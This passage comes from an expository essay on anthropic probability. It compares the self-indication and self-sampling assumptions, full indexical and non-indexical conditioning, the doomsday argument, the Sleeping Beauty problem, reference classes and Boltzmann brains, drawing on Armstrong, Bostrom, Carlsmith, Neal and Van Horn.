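Olum could penalize theories for the number of observers instead of the size of the universe. Bostrom and Ćirković agree that this would deal with both stories, but it also undoes SIA. When you know your birth rank, n is 1 whether the human future is short or long, so SIA doesn't cancel the penalty in priors proportional to 1/N, and the doomsday argument returns.

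### If the universe is infinite

If one theory has finitely many observers and its rival has infinitely many, SIA makes the infinite universe certain, as long as it had some prior probability. Bostrom objects that whether the universe is infinite is an open scientific question, which you can't settle just by noticing that you exist.

Carlsmith, who prefers SIA, also dislikes this result, and he sees a further problem. Suppose God has a button that creates infinitely many copies of you, and he presses it once on heads and twice on tails. SIA gives no clear answer about whether you should favor tails, so its followers don't know how to reason about the infinite universe they are certain they live in. Carlsmith takes comfort in the fact that expected utility theory and the view that we should maximize total well-being also break down when the numbers are infinite, yet people still find them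 useful.

Armstrong's existence update doesn't quite make an infinite universe certain. Your chance of existing can't exceed 1, so if it was 10⁻²⁶ in the finite universe and 1 in the infinite one, the update multiplies the odds in favour of the infinite universe by 10²⁶, and a small enough prior could outweigh that. This limit does little to answer Bostrom's objection. The example also falls outside Armstrong's main claim, because a universe in which chance was certain to produce you would be expected to contain duplicates of you as well.

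### Adding a selection term

Brewer and colleagues propose a way to keep the existence update without the philosopher's conclusion. They accept that SIA fits any statistical method based on likelihoods. In their view, though, your existence is only part of your evidence. Their rule, full indexical conditioning (FIC), multiplies the probability that you exist by the probability that you, among all existing observers, are the one selected. If there are M observers, each with a chance ε of being you, the result is

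εM × 1/M = ε

The likelihood no longer depends on the population, so in Bostrom's story both theories have likelihood ε and the odds stay even. If a theory doesn't fix the population M, its likelihood is ε times the probability that there is at least one observer. Your existence then counts only against theories on which there could easily have been no observers, and that is also the most Bostrom would conclude from it.

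They apply this to the search for life. Suppose life could arise at N sites. It arises at each site with probability θ, and where it does, conscious observers follow with probability φ. You have no idea of the order of magnitude of θ, so you give equal prior probability to each tenfold range. If θ could lie anywhere from 10⁻³⁰ to 1, for instance, the prior probability that it exceeds 0.001 is 10%.

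Your chance of existing is about Nθφε, which is proportional to θ. Updating on your existence alone therefore shifts your probability towards high values of θ until it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. You end up 99.9% sure that life arises at more than one suitable site in a thousand, even if you have never looked at the sky.

With the selection term, the likelihood becomes ε(1 − (1 − θφ)ᴺ). If there are a million sites, this is almost constant once θφ is well above one in a million. Your existence is evidence that θφ is not far below one in a million, since otherwise there would probably be no observers, but you can learn little else from it.

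Brewer and colleagues imagine a professor writing a program that will analyze its user's memories and draw conclusions about the universe, so nobody has to believe that a lottery took place. If there are M observers, the professor can't predict which of them will use the program, and gives each a chance of 1/M. But this assumes that the program will find a user however few observers there are. A professor who wrote a program for Ann alone would have to allow that it might never run, and would give the existence update. The example clarifies the choice between Ann's two outsiders but gives no reason to prefer either.

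FIC also brings back the doomsday argument. If your birth rank is part of what makes you who you are, the existence term is ε for every human future long enough to include your rank, and the selection term is 1/N. The odds of Olum's future of 200 billion people against the one with 200 trillion therefore rise by a factor of a thousand. Brewer and colleagues accept this, and also accept that the last human alive after a catastrophe should, on the same grounds, lower her estimate of how many people had ever lived. Someone from Monaco who knew nothing about national populations could conclude, with a probability of 75%, that Monaco has more people than the United States. They reply that every statistical method misleads people with unusual data, and that few people come from Monaco.

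They say the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. If you want to know what fraction of people in the United Kingdom are Welsh, the class must include at least everyone in the United Kingdom. But if the class contains only you, the selection term becomes 1 and FIC reduces to the existence update, which brings back the philosopher's factor of a trillion. Armstrong derived his formula by shrinking the class in this way, which is harmless under SIA. Brewer and colleagues consider this a mistake, and they need a reason to forbid it besides how implausible the philosopher sounds.

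### Accepting the philosopher's conclusion

Carlsmith thinks the philosopher's conclusion may be what he calls a "good bullet", a result that is unpleasant to accept but leaves you with a simple theory and far fewer problems elsewhere. He compares it to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Some philosophers have spent decades trying to avoid that conclusion and have had to make stranger claims to do so.

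Carlsmith also doubts that you can accept SIA in small cases but reject it in the philosopher's. Suppose you wake in a dark room, and a fair coin toss created two people if it landed heads and one if tails. If SIA makes heads twice as likely as tails here, it should make heads a million times as likely when heads creates a million people, and the reasoning doesn't change at a trillion. Bostrom uses the same continuity to reject SIA in the small cases too. Carlsmith doesn't go as far as saying that we should accept the philosopher's conclusion, since a better theory might turn up.

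Carlsmith and Adelstein add that nobody should be certain of SIA. If you are 90% confident in it and would otherwise consider the two cosmologies equally likely, the smaller universe still has a probability of about 5%, and the experiment is well worth running. This uncertainty makes the philosopher's followers more sensible, but SIA itself still favours the larger universe by a trillion to one.

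Adelstein goes further and argues that every alternative to SIA leads to the doomsday argument and to worse conclusions. If you don't yet know your birth rank, and you think a large population made your existence no more likely than a small one, then learning that you were born early must move you towards a small population, as in the doomsday argument. You could cancel that shift only if you had already raised the probability of a large population because you exist, as SIA requires.

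The doomsday argument has odd consequences when the future depends on chance. Adelstein imagines a device that will destroy the world if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47. If the world survives, humanity will have a thousand times as many people in total. Anyone who accepts the doomsday argument should raise the probability of a 47 from 2% to about 95%, before the device has picked a number. In a stranger story by Bostrom, Adam and Eve, the first humans, firmly decide that unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, they will have a child, which would lead to billions of descendants. By the same reasoning, Adam can then expect the deer to appear.

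Bostrom accepts that Adam may expect it but denies that his plan causes anything. He and Ćirković also have another way out of the doomsday argument. They let the reference class vary with what an observer knows at a given moment, so that people who know they are early needn't count themselves as a sample from everyone who will ever live. Adelstein objects that this doesn't help an Adam who has forgotten everything, wonders whether he is the first human or one of billions, and then hears a voice from heaven tell him that he is the first. If he thought a long and a short human history equally likely, learning that he is first must make the short one more likely. This is a strong argument against anyone who lets the ignorant Adam start at even odds, as SSA does if his reference class includes all humans.

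SSA can also make people presumptuous about the past. In another of Adelstein's examples, archaeologists find good evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric humans lived, all much like us. A philosopher who follows SSA says the data must be wrong, because otherwise it would be improbable for us to be born so late.

Adelstein concedes that SIA has a counterpart to the deer. Suppose someone played poker a hundred years ago, and a finite universe became infinite only if the players were dealt many royal flushes. A follower of SIA should believe in the flushes. Adelstein thinks this is no odder than inferring from traces we find today that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, whereas the deer and the random number lie in the future and can't have left any traces. But we know how Caesar's crossing would have produced the traces. To treat your existence as a trace of the poker game, you have to assume that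 you could have been one of the people it added.

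## Exact copies and Sleeping Beauty

In the cases so far, your chance of existing could depend on which theory was true. The Sleeping Beauty problem removes that dependence. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

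Beauty was certain to exist and wake however the coin landed, so the existence update leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. SIA weights each outcome by the number of wakings that could be the present one. That number is one for heads and two for tails, so the probability of heads under SIA is 1/3. Armstrong's main claim excludes exact duplicates because the two methods give different answers here.

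### Does Beauty learn anything?

The philosopher David Lewis argued for 1/2. On Sunday, Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2, and she already knows that she will wake at least once without knowing the day. She learns nothing relevant to the coin when she wakes, so she has no reason to change that probability. SSA gives the same answer if the reference class contains only Beauty's wakings during the experiment.

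Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out an awkward consequence of answering 1/2. If the experimenters tell Beauty on Monday what day it is, her probability of heads must rise from 1/2 to 2/3, because it had to be Monday if the coin landed heads but could equally well have been Tuesday if it landed tails. But the experimenters don't need the result until Monday night, so they could wait until then to toss the coin. Beauty would then be 2/3 sure that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads. Adam Elga, whose paper started the philosophical debate, reasoned backwards from this case that if 1/2 is right once she knows it is Monday, 1/3 must be right before she knows.

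Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the matter because, as Armstrong notes in his paper on anthropic decision theory, the frequency of heads depends on whether you count runs or wakings. In 1,000 runs there would be about 500 heads and 1,500 wakings, so about half of the runs but only a third of the wakings would involve heads.

### The footnote

In his footnote on duplicates, Armstrong relies on copies soon ceasing to be identical, because each goes on to see different things. If there are N copies and each makes n random yes-or-no observations, your record will almost certainly be unique once n is well above log₂N. If you then update on everything you have observed, you get very nearly the SIA answer.

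For example, suppose Beauty watches a screen that shows n random bits each time she wakes. Any particular string has probability p = 2⁻ⁿ on a given waking. On heads, the chance that she sees it at some point in the experiment is p. On tails she has two chances, so the probability is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². Dividing one by the other gives odds for tails of 2 − 2⁻ⁿ to 1, and so

P(heads) = 1/(3 − 2⁻ⁿ)

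| Bits seen | Odds for tails | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.75 to 1 | 36.4% |
| 5 | 1.97 to 1 | 33.7% |
| 10 | 1.999 to 1 | 33.3% |

It takes more bits to approach SIA's odds when there are more copies. Suppose heads creates one copy of you and tails creates 1,000, so that SIA favors tails by 1,000 to 1. After 5 bits there are only 32 possible strings. Someone has almost certainly seen your string on tails, while the chance on heads is 1/32, so the odds are only about 32 to 1. They rise to about 639 to 1 after 10 bits and 999.5 to 1 after 20. Even at 20 bits there is a 38% chance that some two of the thousand copies have matching strings, but the odds depend on whether another copy matches yours, and the chance of that is only about 0.1%.

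The method is Neal's full non-indexical conditioning (FNC). You update on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists somewhere, and you ignore the fact that this person is you. Neal proposed it as a replacement for both SIA and SSA, which he considers ad hoc. He thinks Lewis was wrong to say that Beauty's evidence would be the same on both days. A fly on the wall may crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday, and her heart rate will differ slightly between the days. She can't infer the day from these details, but her exact experience has two chances to occur if the coin lands tails.

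Another of Neal's examples shows why such trivial details matter. An experimenter recruits between 1 and 20 people, with each number equally likely, and every subject tosses a coin three times. You get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on some subject having recorded this sequence, 20 subjects become about seven times as likely as one. If you also update on your age, hair color, schooling and opinion of rice pudding, 20 subjects become 20 times as likely as one, as under SIA.

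Van Horn (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, extends the method to cases that Neal set aside. If the experimenters put a white marble by Beauty's bed on one day and a black one on the other, in random order, she cannot have the same experience twice, and the probability of heads is exactly 1/3. If Beauty is a computer program that receives identical input on both days, the probability stays at 1/2. On this view, Lewis's logic was sound, but he was wrong to assume that a normal waking contains no relevant information.

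Neal also tells a version of the story with no duplicates. A sailor stays with a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin. On tails, he has a child with each woman. On heads, he has one child, with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child and know all this, but you haven't seen the guidebook either. Your chance of being born was 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, so the probability of heads is now 1/3. This is the existence update Armstrong describes, and your mother would agree with the result. If you later learn that your port comes first, your birth was certain either way, and the probability of heads returns to 1/2, as it does for Beauty under SIA when she learns that it is Monday. A follower of Lewis can accept all of this and still answer 1/2 for Beauty, because she was certain to wake, while the child might never have been born.

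### A change of mind that Beauty can foresee

Under FNC, Beauty assigns heads a probability of 1/2 when she first wakes and has seen no bits. This falls to 0.4 once she sees the first bit, whether it is 0 or 1. Strangely, she knows in advance that she will become less confident of heads, but under FNC she can't lower the probability until she sees the bit.

The 2021 footnote relies on FNC, although Armstrong had concluded in an earlier post on this problem that FNC is inconsistent. In that post he compares a universe containing one copy of you with a universe containing many, say 1,000. Before the copies see anything random, FNC gives even odds. After they have seen enough random bits, it gives odds of 1,000 to 1 for the larger universe, and the copies could all have predicted this change. If they then forget everything except the last bit, the odds fall to 2 to 1, because someone in the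 large universe has almost certainly seen that bit, while the only inhabitant of the small one had an even chance of seeing it.

Van Horn answers that the usual rule, that you can't expect evidence to move you in a known direction, applies to findings that exclude one another. "Beauty sees a 0 at some point" and "Beauty sees a 1 at some point" can both be true if the coin lands tails. Each has a probability of 5/8, so their probabilities add up to more than 1. An outside observer who asks whether Beauty ever sees a 1 might hear no, which would raise the probability of heads to 2/3. But Beauty, like Ann in the machine example, can only ever get a yes. Van Horn's answer shows that FNC makes no arithmetical error, but Beauty's position is still just as odd.

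A commenter on the post objected that Beauty learns which bit she sees today, not just that she sees it at some point. This difference can change the probabilities. If all you know about a family with two children is that at least one was born on a Tuesday, the chance that both were is 1/13, but if you pick one of the children at random and learn that this child was born on a Tuesday, the chance is 1/7. Van Horn replied that "today" has no fixed meaning during the experiment, so probability theory can't deal with statements about it. That is hard to accept because, as another commenter pointed out, if the experimenters hand out cookies on Mondays and ice cream on Tuesdays, Beauty can surely wonder whether she is about to get a cookie.

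In *A challenge for halfers*, Cian Dorr uses the foreseeable change against people who answer 1/2. It seems absurd for Beauty to stay at 1/2 when she knows that whatever she sees on opening her eyes will justify a lower credence in heads, so she may as well lower it now. If she goes straight to 1/3, the inconsistency disappears, but only because she has adopted SIA. She has not yet seen anything that was more likely on tails, so it is hard to call this step Bayesian updating.

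Probabilities under SIA can also change in foreseeable ways. In *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, Armstrong imagines a coin toss after which you are duplicated immediately if the coin lands tails, or a minute later if it lands heads. Under SIA, tails is twice as likely as heads during that minute, and then the odds return to even. He took such cases to show that anthropic probability is not a coherent concept. One commenter replied that you lose information when you are duplicated, because you can no longer be sure that you are the original.

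Other commenters answered that neither rule does harm if you combine it with the right way of making decisions. Suppose Beauty can buy a ticket on each waking that pays one dollar if the coin landed tails. Before she sees any bits, FNC gives even odds, but she is deciding for every waking identical to this one. She would buy two winning tickets on tails and one losing ticket on heads, so the fair price is about 67 cents. After many bits she is deciding for one waking only, but she now thinks tails is twice as likely, so the price is the same. After a single bit, tails has a probability of 60% and an average of 4/3 wakings share her bit, which again gives 67 cents. She can foresee the change in her probability, but nobody can make money from it. This defends her betting well, but it makes her probabilities seem rather unimportant.

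### Universes with only one of you

Outside thought experiments, you may not have any duplicates. Armstrong calls a universe medium-sized if it is larger than the part we can see but you would expect it to contain only one copy of you. Such a universe can be enormous. The Hubble volume, roughly the part we can see, is about 10⁷⁹ (2²⁶²) cubic meters. Suppose every cubic meter held a person, all identical at first. Armstrong takes the human brain to process about 50 bits per second, so after ten seconds each person would have taken in 500 bits. If those bits were random, the chance that anyone else still matched you would be about one in 2²³⁸.

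Real people differ much more than this. Their DNA differs at some 20 million places, and they have had whole lives in which to diverge. Armstrong doesn't give an exact distance to your nearest duplicate, but he says that a universe 10³⁰⁰ times the size of the Hubble volume would still be very small for a medium-sized one. That puts the duplicate more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as far away as the edge of the Hubble volume. Armstrong admits that much of what a brain takes in is redundant, but the margin is large enough to allow for that.

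Under SIA you multiply a theory's prior by the average number of exact copies of you, and under FNC by the probability that there is at least one. These numbers are almost equal in a medium-sized universe, where a second copy is extremely unlikely. SSA with a reference class of exact copies gives the same answer as FNC in any universe, because n/N, the fraction of the class who could be you, is 1 wherever a copy of you exists.

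Armstrong's argument therefore supports this narrow form of SSA as much as it supports SIA, and narrow SSA could equally be described as "Bayesian updating on existence". It counts only against SSA with a broad class, which includes people who are not copies of you and so leads to the doomsday argument. Narrow SSA also shares FNC's inconsistency. If Beauty hears that it is Monday, the class shrinks to her Monday wakings and her credence in heads stays at 1/2, even though hearing "Tuesday" would have made her certain of tails.

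### Bostrom's case for a broad class

Bostrom argues for a broad reference class in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, partly using John Leslie's Two Batches example. An experimenter plans to raise three people of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex many centuries later. You are female and learn that you are in the experiment. Leslie says you should be almost certain that the large batch is female, because if everyone bets that their own sex is in the majority, 5,000 people win and three lose. You can't object that your genes made you female in any case. Bostrom concludes that men and women belong in the same reference class, and that similar examples would put tall and short people, or rich and poor people, in the same class.

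If the class contains both sexes, SSA gives a probability of 5,000/5,003, or 99.94%, that the large batch is female. If it contains only the women, SSA gives 50%, which seems wrong. A class of exact copies also gives the right answer, because a woman exactly like you has 5,000 chances to exist if the large batch is female and three if it is not. SIA gives the same odds of 5,000 to 3. Two Batches is therefore evidence against classes of intermediate size, but it gives no reason to prefer the broadest class to the narrowest.

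Bostrom has a stronger reason for using a broad reference class, which Neal calls the problem of freak observers. In a large enough universe, someone makes every possible observation, if only because instruments fail. Suppose your measurements show that the cosmic background radiation is the same in all directions. If the class contains only your exact copies, a theory on which the radiation varies with direction predicts your evidence just as well, because somewhere an observer with your memories has been misled. With a broad class, your evidence favors the theory on which most observers get your result. Narrow SSA and FNC both fail here. SIA still works if the number of observers is finite, because it weights theories by how many observers have your evidence. Neal and Armstrong avoid the problem by setting such universes aside. Armstrong acknowledges that the universe appears to be infinite,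 but says that people in most fields ignore this without harm.

Armstrong argues against broad reference classes on the grounds that you should reason as a typical member of a class only if membership is all you know about yourself. This condition always holds for the class of your exact copies, but not for the class of humans, since you also know your century and your name. Bostrom would reply that you can use SSA to take these further facts into account even if you have always known them.

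Armstrong also finds only two reference classes natural, exact copies and everything that has ever existed. Bostrom can't accept the second because he excludes rocks, arguing that a rock can't make a bet and you could never wonder whether you were one. He leaves open whether to include gifted chimpanzees, Neanderthals and people who can't follow the reasoning. People who choose different classes can disagree even if they have the same information. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* gives an example in which everyone knows that future humans will all be of one sex, but not which. Men and women who each count only their own sex will expect future humans to be of the opposite sex, and so will disagree with each other. Armstrong thinks broad classes belong in ethics and decision theory, where you may have to ask whose welfare you care about or who will make the same choice as you.

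He takes a similar view of Boltzmann brains, which are observers that form by chance fluctuation with a full set of false memories and then fall apart. In a vast universe they could greatly outnumber the ordinary people who share your memories, and SIA would then make you almost certain that you are a Boltzmann brain. In a footnote, Armstrong offers FNC as a partial solution. Boltzmann brains have no future experiences, so updating on what you see next rules them out. But other fluctuations would produce brains that falsely remember seeing that as well. Armstrong prefers to use "a bit of decision theory". His decisions matter only if he is not a Boltzmann brain, so he starts by assuming that he exists and isn't one.
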